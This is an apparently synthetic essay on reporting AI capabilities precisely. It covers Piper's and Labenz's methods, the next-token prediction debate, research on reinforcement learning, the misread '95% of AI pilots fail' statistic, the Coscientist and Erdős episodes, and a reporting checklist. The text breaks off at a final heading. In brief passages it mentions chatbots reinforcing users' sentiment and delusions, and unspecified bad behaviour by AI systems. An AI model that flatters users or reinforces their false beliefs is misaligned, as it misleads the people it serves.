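# Reporting AI capabilities accurately, without overselling or dismissing them

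## What Piper and Labenz ask of writers

The journalist Kelsey Piper and Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who hosts the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, are among those who argue that people who write about AI should say precisely what a system can do, and on what evidence, without exaggerating or dismissing the result. Both explained their views in interviews with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a long-form podcast. The interviews were almost five years apart, and the two guests had different jobs in mind.

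A capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions. For example, a phone app might translate printed French menus into English and, in good light, get nine dishes in ten right. This description includes a task, a condition and a success rate. A writer who reports that the app "speaks French" is overselling it, or describing its capability as greater, more general or more reliable than the evidence shows. A writer who calls it a dictionary with a camera and tells readers not to bother is dismissing it, because they describe its capability as smaller than the evidence shows or not worth attention. Both writers may have used the app, and each could probably point to a translation that supports their description.

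### Capability, use and danger

Reports on AI often merge the questions of what a system can do, how much people use it, and how dangerous it is. These need separate answers, as three examples from Labenz's second interview with 80,000 Hours, published at the start of 2024, show. Labenz judged that AI could already go through the case files of Detroit residents and flag benefits they probably qualify for, but somebody would first have to get the city to adopt it. People grew deeply attached to Replika, an app that offers a virtual friend, even though the 2022 version was very simple software. Labenz also described American police departments that ran a face-recognition search, got a match and arrested the person on no other evidence, in some cases wrongly. A more accurate system would make fewer false matches, but the wrongful arrests also depended on officers who never checked whether the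 suspect could have been at the scene.

Piper has complained about the same muddle among critics of AI. In a 2026 column on the writer Ed Zitron, excerpted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, she listed his simultaneous doubts about whether AI has any uses, whether those uses have economic value, whether the revenue figures are real, and whether adoption is a fad. She objected that nobody can sort so many doubts by plausibility. Each doubt needs its own evidence, since sales figures, for example, can't show whether a model can repair a broken program.

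### Piper's standards for explaining a field

Piper's reporting standards come from *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in 2019. She had joined Vox a few months earlier to write for Future Perfect, a section inspired by effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The interview is mainly about journalism as a career. It predates ChatGPT by almost four years, so her remarks on AI are advice on how to explain a research field. She made her sharpest case against dismissal in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), a column in The Argument that disputes the claim that language models merely predict the next word.

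Much of the advice grew out of one article of more than 5,000 words, "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity". Vox gave Piper several weeks to write it and several more to revise it. Her editor began by writing down about ten questions that an intelligent outsider would ask, such as why people couldn't just turn a dangerous AI off. Vox trained its writers to assume that readers are smart but know nothing about the topic. Such readers can't supply a qualification that the writer left out, so the assumption matters for accuracy as well as clarity.

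Piper also wanted readers to have an accurate picture of a divided field. The experts she spoke to in 2019 tended to hold one of two views. Some thought the safety of advanced AI was important and wanted people working on it now. Others thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work, was so distant that nobody yet knew enough to make such work useful. She told Wiblin and Harris that this second view is very different from saying there is nothing to worry about. Writing only that "experts disagree" would hide that difference, so she thought writers had to explain why some people expected AGI fairly soon and others thought it was centuries away. She also wanted to avoid false balance. Vox expected its reporters to take a stance on who was right, but only after they had found the strongest version of the opposing view. Piper thought even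 people whose views the writer rejects should feel that the article described those views accurately.

Another of Piper's rules is that writers shouldn't use the common worry that a self-driving car will run somebody over to promote concern about advanced AI. She thought the two were different sorts of problem, so linking them this way would be misleading. But she did link advanced AI to the biased and opaque algorithms of the day, because she thought the same training techniques produced both sets of problems. The rule therefore depends on a technical judgement about which problems share a cause, and a reader who doubts that judgement will find the rule less convincing.

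Piper would not write about AI ending death or colonising the galaxy, partly because she didn't feel confident speculating about what advanced systems would make possible. She also worried that exciting stories might push companies and countries to race, so she tried to make AI "as un-sexy as possible". Only the first reason concerns accuracy. In 2019 both reasons led to the same choice, but they can conflict. If a system does something wonderful and the evidence is good, a writer who keeps the story dull for fear of a race is dismissing what the system can do.

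Piper also said she tries not to cover studies that astonish her, because blockbuster results are so often wrong. That seems right for single studies in social science, where she mostly applied the rule. But in a field where startling results keep holding up, it would make a reporter consistently late to report them.

Her last standard was to publish forecasts that anyone can score. She and her colleague Dylan Matthews wrote sixteen predictions about 2019 and gave each a probability. Readers can check forecasts like these because the events are definite and, over many forecasts, the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 60% likely should happen about 60% of the time. They can't score a vague prediction, such as that the president "will be a disappointment", because the pundit who made it can claim success whatever happens. Piper expected to get some of her predictions wrong but still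 wanted readers to know her record so they could decide how far to trust her.

Two of the forecasts were about AI. Piper gave a 90% chance that fully autonomous cars would not be commercially available that year, and a 50% chance that DeepMind, Google's AI sister company, would make a big advance on a new kind of problem. She had trouble wording the DeepMind forecast because it was unclear what makes an advance big, and whether an impressive result counts if the techniques behind it are familiar. By the time of the interview, DeepMind had presented AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Piper was ready to count her forecast as fulfilled, although she thought AlphaStar was a smaller step than the company's earlier Go-playing program. A stricter judge could have scored it the other way because she had given a precise probability to a vaguely defined event, a common problem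 in forecasts about capability.

### Labenz and the scout's method

Labenz came to the subject as a customer of OpenAI, which in 2022 gave his company, Waymark, early access to the model that became GPT-4. Waymark uses AI to make video advertisements from text. He then joined the red team, a group of outsiders who probe a model for flaws before its release. In his first interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in November 2023, he said he developed his idea of an AI scout there. Some of the other testers reported that the new model was no improvement on GPT-3. Labenz, who had dropped his other work to test it around the clock, was sure they were prompting it badly, and he posted alternative prompts that got much better results. A report that a model failed may therefore reflect the tester's prompting more than the model's abilities.

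The name comes from the writer Julia Galef, who uses "scout mindset" for the habit of trying to see things as they are. In the second interview, Labenz said that a scout tries to be accurate "above all else" and gives the generals the clearest picture possible, and the generals decide what to do. He did not ask everybody to be a scout. He said somebody has to recruit for the army and somebody has to bang the drum, and he thought it could be reasonable for a person to take on the job of raising the alarm, though he found some alarm-raisers far too inflammatory. The norm therefore applies only to people who describe what AI can do, including alarm-raisers when they do so.

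Labenz's method starts with using the systems. He told listeners of 80,000 Hours to try several of the latest products, and suggested giving ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, which writes and runs code, a small data file to explore. The tool sometimes fails to load the file, detects the error and tries again without being asked. A polished demonstration might well cut that part, which shows both that the tool makes errors and that it can respond to them without help.

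The next step is to choose questions whose answers you can judge. Someone who knows no chemistry cannot tell a good answer about chemistry from a bad one, and the same is true of nearly every field. Labenz therefore recommends starting with questions whose answers you know well, or with your own data, until you have learned how far to trust the system. You then report on the part you can judge. A tax lawyer who has tried fifty tax law questions has learned something about how the system handles tax law, but a doctor should assess its answers about medicine.

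The final step is to pool the reports. Labenz calls understanding AI "a collective enterprise" and wants testers with different expertise, because any one person can characterise only a small portion of what a general system can do. He had tried to follow the whole story of AI alone, with no major blind spots, and thought he had managed it through 2022 and perhaps into early 2023, before the volume of research became too much. By the time of the first interview, he was wondering whether a team or a new organisation would have to take over.

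The method has gaps. Questions with known answers tend to test settled knowledge, and Labenz concluded from the red team that GPT-4 did best on routine tasks with an established best practice. A tester who asks only such questions may come away too impressed. A tester can also underrate the model by marking down an answer that is better than the one he has in mind. Pooling reports helps little if the testers are alike. Demsas argues in *AI discourse is out of touch* that the people who shape public debate, from tech workers and chief executives to journalists and politicians, share a narrow range of experience and mistake it for the norm. Even a thousand reports from that group would leave out most kinds of work.

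### Selective examples

Labenz remarked in the second interview that with AI you can always find an example to support your case, and always a counterexample. A medical study he had discussed on his own podcast, in an excerpt that 80,000 Hours included in the first interview, has both. Researchers at Harvard Medical School tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 934 diagnostic image challenges and 69 clinicopathological conferences, which are detailed teaching cases. The model outperformed the human respondents overall and matched them in radiology. It also missed obvious diagnoses, and it did worse when the researchers added images to text that was already highly informative. One writer could open an article with a case that the model got right and most doctors got wrong, and another with an obvious illness that it missed. Both articles would be true, but readers of either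 wouldn't know how often such cases occur.

Out of a thousand tasks, a system that succeeds 95% of the time will fail at about fifty, enough for a damning article, while a system that succeeds 5% of the time will complete about fifty, enough for a dazzling demonstration. One success proves that the system can do the task under some conditions, and one failure proves that it is not perfectly reliable. To conclude more than that, a reader has to know how many attempts there were and who picked the examples.

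Often nobody picked the examples dishonestly. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that provocative stories get shared and nuanced ones don't, so what readers see has already been filtered. Labenz gets most of his AI news from Twitter, where he says many people take extreme positions to get noticed. He has written for attention himself, opening one thread by asking whether he had got Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fired. He immediately answered that he didn't think so, and he called the hook deliberately clickbaity. Hands-on testing is partly a defence against this filter, since the tester also sees the dull failures and successes.

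### Where the two differ

Piper's job in 2019 was to explain a field to newcomers. She might spend a day talking to five experts, read a good deal, and put together a limited but accurate account of something she had known little about. Her evidence was mostly what specialists told her, and she admitted this was a weakness because each specialist has a personal take on the field. Labenz tests products and follows research papers, which puts him closer to the systems. But his findings go out of date with the next release, and readers should bear in mind that his company builds on the kind of model he assesses.

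Piper assigned probabilities to predictions about the coming year and waited until it ended to check them. Labenz concentrates on the present, because he thinks much of what people imagine as the future already exists, and anyone can check a claim about an existing system right away. He doesn't object to forecasting, and hopes understanding the present better will improve it.

The contrast has since softened. Piper now writes for the magazine The Argument, where she published *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025). For her 2026 column, she ran a small language model on her own laptop to show readers its output. Labenz has kept scouting, and his talk *Superintelligence Scouting Report* (2025) covered both breakthroughs and bad behaviour by AI systems. He now does some of this live on a morning show. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026), a selection from the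 show, includes discussion of two major model launches from the same week.

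## How accurate-sounding claims dismiss AI

In *Highbrow climate misinformation*, the philosopher Joseph Heath describes false beliefs that he meets mostly among other university professors. One comes from a Guardian headline that blamed "just 100 companies" for 71% of global emissions. Many of the 100 are states or state-owned firms, and investor-owned corporations account for less than half of those emissions. A careful reader can find this further down in the article, but many people conclude that private business causes most of climate change. Heath calls such misinformation highbrow partly because of who believes it, and partly because the text often contains the accurate claim but frames it so that most readers misunderstand it.

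Piper borrowed the term to describe the claim that AI only predicts the next word. Another popular claim, that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail, fits Heath's description even better.

### Harper's warning

In "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works" (The Atlantic, 6 June 2025), Tyler Austin Harper called language models "impressive probability gadgets" that write by making statistical guesses about the next word. He also wrote that they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything.

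Most of the article is about people, as a Dutch summary headed *The Atlantic 06-06-25 What happens when people don't understand how AI works* shows. Harper argued that AI executives encourage the public to see a mind where there is none, and that this leaves users vulnerable to harm. Some believed that ChatGPT was a divine guide. Companies were also promoting AI friends and therapists, though he thought friendship requires give and take with another human. He described the exploitation of workers who moderate traumatic material to train the models. He ended hopefully, saying that most Americans already distrust AI and that explaining what it can and can't do might protect them from the worst harms.

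Much of this holds whatever the models can do. People can doubt that a product can replace a friend without a theory of word prediction. The next-word claim even undermines the warning about delusions. The blogger jsr6720 quoted Harper's sentence, called it an oversimplification that still captures the main point, and then worried that the machine "is trained to reinforce your sentiment". That worry concerns a later stage of training, which Harper's sentence leaves out.

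### Piper's reply

In her column for The Argument, Piper mainly objects that Harper described only the first stage of building a chatbot. To show what that stage produces, she typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base model of GPT-2, which has had no post-training. It continued her words as if they came from a history book, inventing a president who resigned "under fire" and was later elected to Congress. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, the model treated it as more text to continue and produced a rambling passage about a Mrs Taylor and an old letter.

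Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, responded to the same request with a poem that correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes. The poem's metre was shaky, a flaw Claude identified when Piper asked for a critique, but the poem was plainly an attempt at the task. Piper credits this to two further stages of training. Instruction tuning trains the model to follow requests. Reinforcement learning then rewards accurate answers that satisfy the user, and also teaches the model to refuse some requests.

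Piper's demonstration uses GPT-2, which lacks a modern chatbot's post-training but is also far smaller. She admits that it is a very weak text predictor. A much larger base model would know more history, and might well answer if the prompt looked like a page of quiz questions with answers. The test shows that a base model doesn't reliably treat a question as something to answer, but it can't show how much of Claude's ability comes from post-training.

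The difference between the stages is clearer in the mathematics. Pretraining adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible over a huge collection of text:

loss = sum of −log p(next token, given the earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The model therefore achieves a low loss by giving high probability to whatever the author wrote, true or false.

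Reinforcement learning has a different goal. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set it out for problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward = average of r(prompt, answer), over training prompts and the model's own answers

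The model writes a whole answer, and a checker sets the reward r to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that solves one problem half the time and never solves another has an average expected reward of 0.25 across the two. The model has no author's text to match, so a correct answer that nobody has written before earns full reward.

### What "predicting the next word" leaves open

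One of Piper's readers replied that "all LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors". This is right as a description of the output. After training, a chatbot still calculates a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Piper goes too far when she calls Harper's description simply false, although "prediction" is an imprecise word for the process once the probabilities no longer estimate what a human author would have written.

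Describing a system as choosing one token after another rules out almost nothing. The probability of any text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Any system that writes text can therefore, in principle, fit the description, whatever happens inside it. A machine that wrote only correct proofs would fit it as well as one that wrote only nonsense, and telling them apart would require reading their output.

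Piper also points out that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request, which seems odd for a machine that supposedly gives the most likely continuation. This is one of her weaker arguments, because once a user has asked for a strange sentence, a strange sentence is the likely continuation.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave her critics a better answer in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He separates the process that shaped a system from the way the system works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing long division isn't thinking about either. Similarly, training on next-token prediction can produce internal calculations that look nothing like a table of word frequencies. Alexander's example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents quantities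 such as the position in the line as spiral-like curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Claude is literally predicting the next token, but that phrase doesn't describe the method it uses. Alexander hasn't shown that a model's internal methods work well for any particular job, which again takes testing.

### How much comes from post-training

Piper went further and wrote that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from the work done after pretraining. The same reader believed nearly the opposite, that almost all of a model's information is already in the base model. Researchers have been debating a narrower version of this question, whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using the ones it has.

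Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many tries at each problem and counting it as solved if any try was right. A model that gets a problem right 2% of the time will probably fail on a single try, but has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 128. The models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on single tries, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved around 9% more of the problems at 128 tries than the version trained with reinforcement learning did.

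Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's working on the hardest grade-school problems it had answered, and found sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 out of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at reaching solutions they could already find. They also found that distillation, another kind of post-training, can add new patterns of reasoning by training a model on a stronger one's answers. So even this paper doesn't attribute every ability to the base model.

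Later results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a three-dollar experiment on a model with 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's single-try score on a set of mathematics problems by 2.1 percentage points, but the base model solved more problems when both had 64 tries. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of a family of synthetic puzzles even with 128 tries at each, then solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. That model had already been instruction-tuned, so the gain came on top of earlier post-training.

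The many-tries measure also has a problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that continued training on problems a model can already solve makes its answers less varied, which lowers its many-tries score whether or not the model has learned anything new. The paper also reports that some problems the base model had failed became solvable during training.

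*Primitives and Paths* (November 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur, so it has nothing to reward in a model that never reaches a full solution. In the paper's synthetic experiments, it improved only models that already succeeded some of the time. Training a model to combine its existing skills produced a few successes, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that the length of training can also matter, since prolonged training can start to strengthen rare successful solutions after first exploiting common ones.

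Piper's "almost all" is therefore too strong as a claim about where abilities originate, but easier to defend as a claim about what users see. A chatbot that is right the first time has a different capability from a base model that needs 128 tries and someone with an answer key to pick out the right one. The evidence also comes largely from small open models working on mathematics and code. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on Claude or ChatGPT because their base models aren't public.

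### Should you expect a very smart person?

Piper also argues from what the systems do. While she worked on her column, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was modifying the video game Pathfinder: Wrath of the Righteous for her. It had added three dozen minor characters and rewritten dialogue that annoyed her. When the game crashed, she told Claude that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. Claude found it, read the message and fixed the fault, and the game ran. This is good evidence that an agent could complete a long, fiddly job with little help in early 2026.

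From experiences like this, she concluded that for almost all tasks on a computer, you will predict Claude best by expecting what a "very smart, very motivated human" would do. Some readers disagreed. One had asked Claude to add a major feature to a program and spent so long hunting for subtle bugs that he saved no time and may have lost some. Another asked whether she would give it a credit card and let it book her holiday. That question is partly about trust, which depends on how bad a rare mistake would be as well as on how well the system usually performs.

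A more general difficulty is that people's skills come in familiar bundles. An accountant who can sort out a company's taxes can also add up a restaurant bill. AI's skills are much less even, and a system may do very well on one problem and fail on a similar one. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* takes its title from a term for this pattern, and its example is a sum about picking kiwis with an irrelevant remark that five of them were smaller than average. In 2025, Apple researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. Those models are now old, but even the best models still miss some questions in Humanity's First Exam, a November 2026 test that people find easy.

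Piper's rule is still more useful to a reader than expecting a parrot. But someone who thinks of Claude as a brilliant colleague will check only the hard parts of its work, because a person that capable would rarely get the easy parts wrong, and so may miss mistakes Claude makes there.

### How 5% became "95% fail"

The second claim is about business. On 18 August 2025, Fortune ran the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report* that the vast majority of pilot programmes had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Technology shares fell that week. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, gave the statistic as one supposed reason, along with Sam Altman's remark about a bubble in AI startups. Other outlets repeated the number, and Storm still cites it in a 2026 working paper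 as a finding that 95% of pilots in American firms bring no return.

The source was *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Of the organisations asked about AI tools made for specific business tasks, 60% had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The corresponding figures for general-purpose chatbots were far higher, at 80%, 50% and 40%.

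Fortune didn't invent the misreading. Challapally and colleagues use the 5% figure in several ways, and what they are counting changes each time:

| What they count | What they write that 5% achieve |
|---|---|
| Organisations | Any return at all (the other 95% get "zero return") |
| AI pilots integrated into the business | "Millions in value" |
| Custom AI tools | Reaching production |
| Large companies | AI tools built into their work at scale |

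They also refer to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions", which Estrada quoted. The chart with the 60%, 20% and 5% figures is in the same document, and it shows that most of the 95% had never run a pilot. This fits the pattern Heath described, in which the accurate figures are available but the summary leads readers to overlook them.

### Wiblin's correction

Wiblin (2026) criticised the statistic on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He compared the headline to saying that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages when 80% have never been on a date. If 20% of organisations ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, he argued, then about a quarter of pilots worked.

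The arithmetic is right, and a quarter is a much better reading of the chart than one in twenty. But the chart counts organisations, and one organisation can run many pilots. Suppose ten organisations ran five pilots each, and three of them had one success each. Three organisations in ten would have succeeded, but 47 of the 50 pilots, or 94%, would have failed. The interviewers asked how many pilots each organisation had launched and how many it had deployed at scale, but Challapally and colleagues don't publish those counts, so nobody can work out the failure rate for pilots from their report.

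The numbers are also very small. Wiblin infers that the chart rests on interviews with 52 organisations, so the 5% would be two or three of them. If three out of 52 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval (a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data) runs from roughly 2% to 16%. If three out of the ten or so that ran pilots succeeded, it runs from roughly 11% to 60%. Both ranges assume a random sample, and Challapally and colleagues warn that organisations willing to talk about their AI projects may differ from the rest. Wiblin acknowledges the problem and concludes that the study is too weak for us to learn anything new about AI from it. That is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the headline should have been that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit".

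Under the chart, the researchers define success as a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit and loss, or both, as reported by users or executives. This definition doesn't require a profit, so a tool that saved staff a lot of time but only broke even could qualify, although Wiblin lists break-even projects among the failures. An appendix gives a second definition, which is deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable performance indicators.

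The written summary of his episode makes a slip much like the one he was correcting. According to the summary, over 90% of staff in the surveyed companies regularly use tools like ChatGPT. In their main text, Challapally and colleagues report that over 90% of the companies had workers who regularly used such tools, although the label on their own chart confuses the share of companies with the share of staff.

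Another pair of figures casts doubt on the whole data set. Challapally and colleagues write that custom tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. No mix of those rates can average 25%, let alone 5%, so they must measure something different. Estrada misreported this result too, writing that in-house tools succeed one-third as often as bought ones, when the correct ratio is about half. Kahn repeated the mistake.

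### The sample and the authors' interests

Estrada also got the sample size wrong, reporting 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. The researchers had interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. Wiblin complains that Fortune never corrected the record, and Estrada's article still carried the wrong numbers in November 2026. But the magazine printed the right ones the day after her article appeared, when Lichtenberg (2025) covered the same research in *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming*. Two days after that, Kahn repeated the wrong ones.

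Wiblin also says that the full report wasn't publicly available when the story spread, and that Fortune's link led to a form asking for personal details. That may have been true on the first morning. By 19 August, Ramel (2025) had given the correct sample and pointed readers to the report in a public GitHub repository. A reporter who picked up the story later that week could have checked the report.

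His complaint about conflicts of interest holds up better. He found that all four authors were developing or selling AI agent systems. They concluded that business tools fail because they don't learn or remember, recommended agents as the remedy, and named NANDA among the frameworks that would help companies succeed. They acknowledged working with NANDA and explained what it builds, but didn't declare this as a competing interest. Kahn had raised the same concern three days after the first story, but added that he saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the survey.

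Even a sound version of the statistic would be weak evidence of what AI can do. Challapally and colleagues mostly blamed tools that fitted poorly into daily work, and Estrada wrote that model quality wasn't the core problem. The interviewees were less sure, rating concerns about output quality as the second-biggest barrier, after reluctance to adopt new tools.

Sceptics about the returns from AI have better evidence than the 95% figure. Storm cites a 2026 survey of 6,000 firms in four countries, in which around 80% of those actively using generative AI reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years.

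## How reports oversell AI, and what a precise report contains

Labenz corrects enthusiasts as well as sceptics. In his second interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed a system from Carnegie Mellon University that people on Twitter had described as "AI can do science". He called this a bit of an overstatement and suggested "text-2-protocol" instead. A user types a request, and the system writes instructions for laboratory equipment. He said the system could produce a physical sample of aspirin but couldn't come up with good hypotheses for a new cancer drug.

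### What the Carnegie Mellon system did

Coscientist ran on GPT-4 and could search the web, read equipment manuals, run code and control a laboratory robot. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of the system on several tasks. Aspirin appears only in a planning test, in which the researchers rated written plans for making seven compounds on a scale of 1 to 5. The version that searched the web got full marks for aspirin every time. The substances Coscientist made in the lab came from two well-known reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. It chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program, correcting an error after consulting the manual. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

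So Labenz's correction oversold the aspirin result. It also left out a test that went beyond writing protocols. Coscientist chose conditions for a reaction, received the yield and chose again, for up to 20 rounds, and its choices improved as it went. But the yields came from existing datasets, and the researchers couldn't be sure that GPT-4 hadn't been trained on them.

The cancer drug comes from an earlier version of the work, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), in which Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes asked the system to develop a new one. It looked up current trends, picked a biological target, chose a compound and planned how to make it, but nobody carried out the plan. The system could therefore produce a hypothesis. Labenz's view that it couldn't produce good ones was reasonable, but nobody had tested it.

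Between April and December 2023, the researchers toned down their wording from "remarkably high reasoning capabilities" to "appreciable reasoning capabilities". The April version reported that the system had identified coloured liquids from measurements of the light they absorbed. The December version added that the system had needed a prompt to think about how colours absorb light.

### Safety figures without the storms

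Labenz also discounted the safety figures for self-driving cars. Tesla, Waymo and Cruise had published numbers suggesting that their cars were safer than human drivers, but a car that can hand back control doesn't have to drive in the worst conditions. When a thunderstorm broke while Labenz was using a borrowed Tesla, the car alerted him to take over. He guessed that even after a correction of "a couple X", the cars would be about as safe as people.

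A made-up example shows why some discount is necessary. Suppose people crash once per million miles in dry weather and five times per million in storms, and do a tenth of their driving in storms. Their overall rate is 1.4 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car that drives only in dry weather and crashes 1.2 times per million miles has a lower rate than that, even though people are safer than the car in dry weather. The right discount depends on how often people crash on the same roads in the same weather, so Labenz's "couple X" is only a guess.

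### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found published papers that already solved them. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post. Finding papers that a specialist had missed is useful, and Weil could have reported that instead.

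The correction removed one piece of evidence that AI could solve open problems, but it didn't show that AI was far from solving them. A year later OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so no fast way to do it is likely to exist. OpenAI also supplied a version for Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. It was therefore a mistake to conclude from the Erdős episode that language models can only look up old results.

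### Does the press mainly oversell?

Some critics think overselling is the main fault of AI journalism. Loewinger interviewed several of them for *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, a 2024 report on the radio programme On the Media. Sam Harnett, a former technology reporter, thought AI coverage was repeating the mistakes he and others had made when covering Uber and similar companies. Reporters had written first-person product reviews, adopted industry words such as "rideshare" and presented founders as heroes.

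Julia Angwin, founder of the news organisation Proof News, gave the example of Devin, which the startup Cognition presented as an AI software engineer. The public couldn't use Devin, so reporters relied on the company's videos. Carl Brown, a programmer with 35 years' experience, repeated one of the filmed tasks in 36 minutes. Timestamps in the video showed that Devin had taken more than six hours, and Brown found that it spent some of that time fixing its own errors.

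Angwin also challenged the claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, the American test for new lawyers. OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed before. Eric Martínez, an MIT researcher, recalculated the ranking and put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time, and at about the 48th among those who passed. Angwin gave the 48th percentile without its comparison group and said incorrectly that Martínez had rerun the test. A precise report would state the comparison group for both OpenAI's figure and Angwin's.

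Other critics object to the vocabulary. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "AI" itself as a marketing term in *The AI Con* (2025). In a 2025 Q&A with the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the technology critic Max Read wanted journalists to drop "AGI" because it has no accepted, measurable definition. He added that talk of its imminent arrival helps AI companies raise money. He also disputed that journalists underestimate AI, calling the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest newspapers "unquestionably non-skeptics".

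Some of those columnists thought the larger danger was underestimating AI. Ezra Klein of the New York Times had heard from people in AI laboratories and government that AGI would arrive in two to three years. His colleague Kevin Roose wrote that AI was "bigger than most people understand", and Casey Newton, another technology journalist, had warned sceptics against playing down what it can do. Read's complaint about definitions still applies, because nobody can judge whether a forecast of AGI was right without agreeing on what counts as AGI.

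The critics' examples show that reporters oversell AI, but not how often. Largely the same press spread the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, so a taste for striking stories may explain more of this overselling than a bias in AI's favour does. Critics of AI hype can also overreach. Angwin told Loewinger that journalists should assess the present and recent past rather than predict the future. But in the same programme she praised a prediction that AI would take years to get as smart as cats, and said she should have published it instead of her column.

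Reporters have incentives both to oversell AI and to dismiss it. Companies choose what to announce and who gets early access, so a reporter who depends on that access has a reason to report favourably. Labenz has had such access, and AI companies also sponsor his podcast. This doesn't make his reports wrong, but listeners should know about it and give more weight to claims they can check. On the other side, Camille Bromley, who interviewed Read, wondered whether journalists are reflexively sceptical of AI because it might replace them.

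### A checklist

These cases suggest seven things that a report on a capability should include.

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Readers take a 2023 result for GPT-4 as a description of today's AI |
| Task | A written plan for aspirin turns into a sample of aspirin |
| Success criterion | "Solved" covers both finding an old proof and inventing a new one |
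| Number of tries, and any help | Readers don't learn that Coscientist needed a hint |
| Human comparison | GPT-4 is in the 90th, 62nd or 48th percentile, depending on the group |
| Cost, in money or time | Nobody notices that Devin spent six hours on a 36-minute job |
| What was not shown | An untested drug proposal passes for a discovery |

A short news story may not have room for all seven, but the reporter should know them before writing the headline.

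### Humanity's First Exam and the number of tries

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

The Google researchers also measured consistency. They arranged the questions in 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

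The two results together suggest that the leading models' errors cluster on particular questions. Repeated attempts at four variants require at least eight correct answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get eight in a row right only about 78% of the time (0.97⁸). The leading models did so more often than that.

A precise report would also explain how the researchers chose the questions. Each family began with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and reviewers kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. The leading models would therefore probably score higher on randomly chosen easy questions. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, so someone who uses a model only for text should expect fewer of these failures.

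*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reported that even the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "fails nearly 8% of the time". But the 8% is the share of families in which the model was not perfectly consistent. The leading models got only 2% to 4% of individual answers wrong.

### METR's 27 hours

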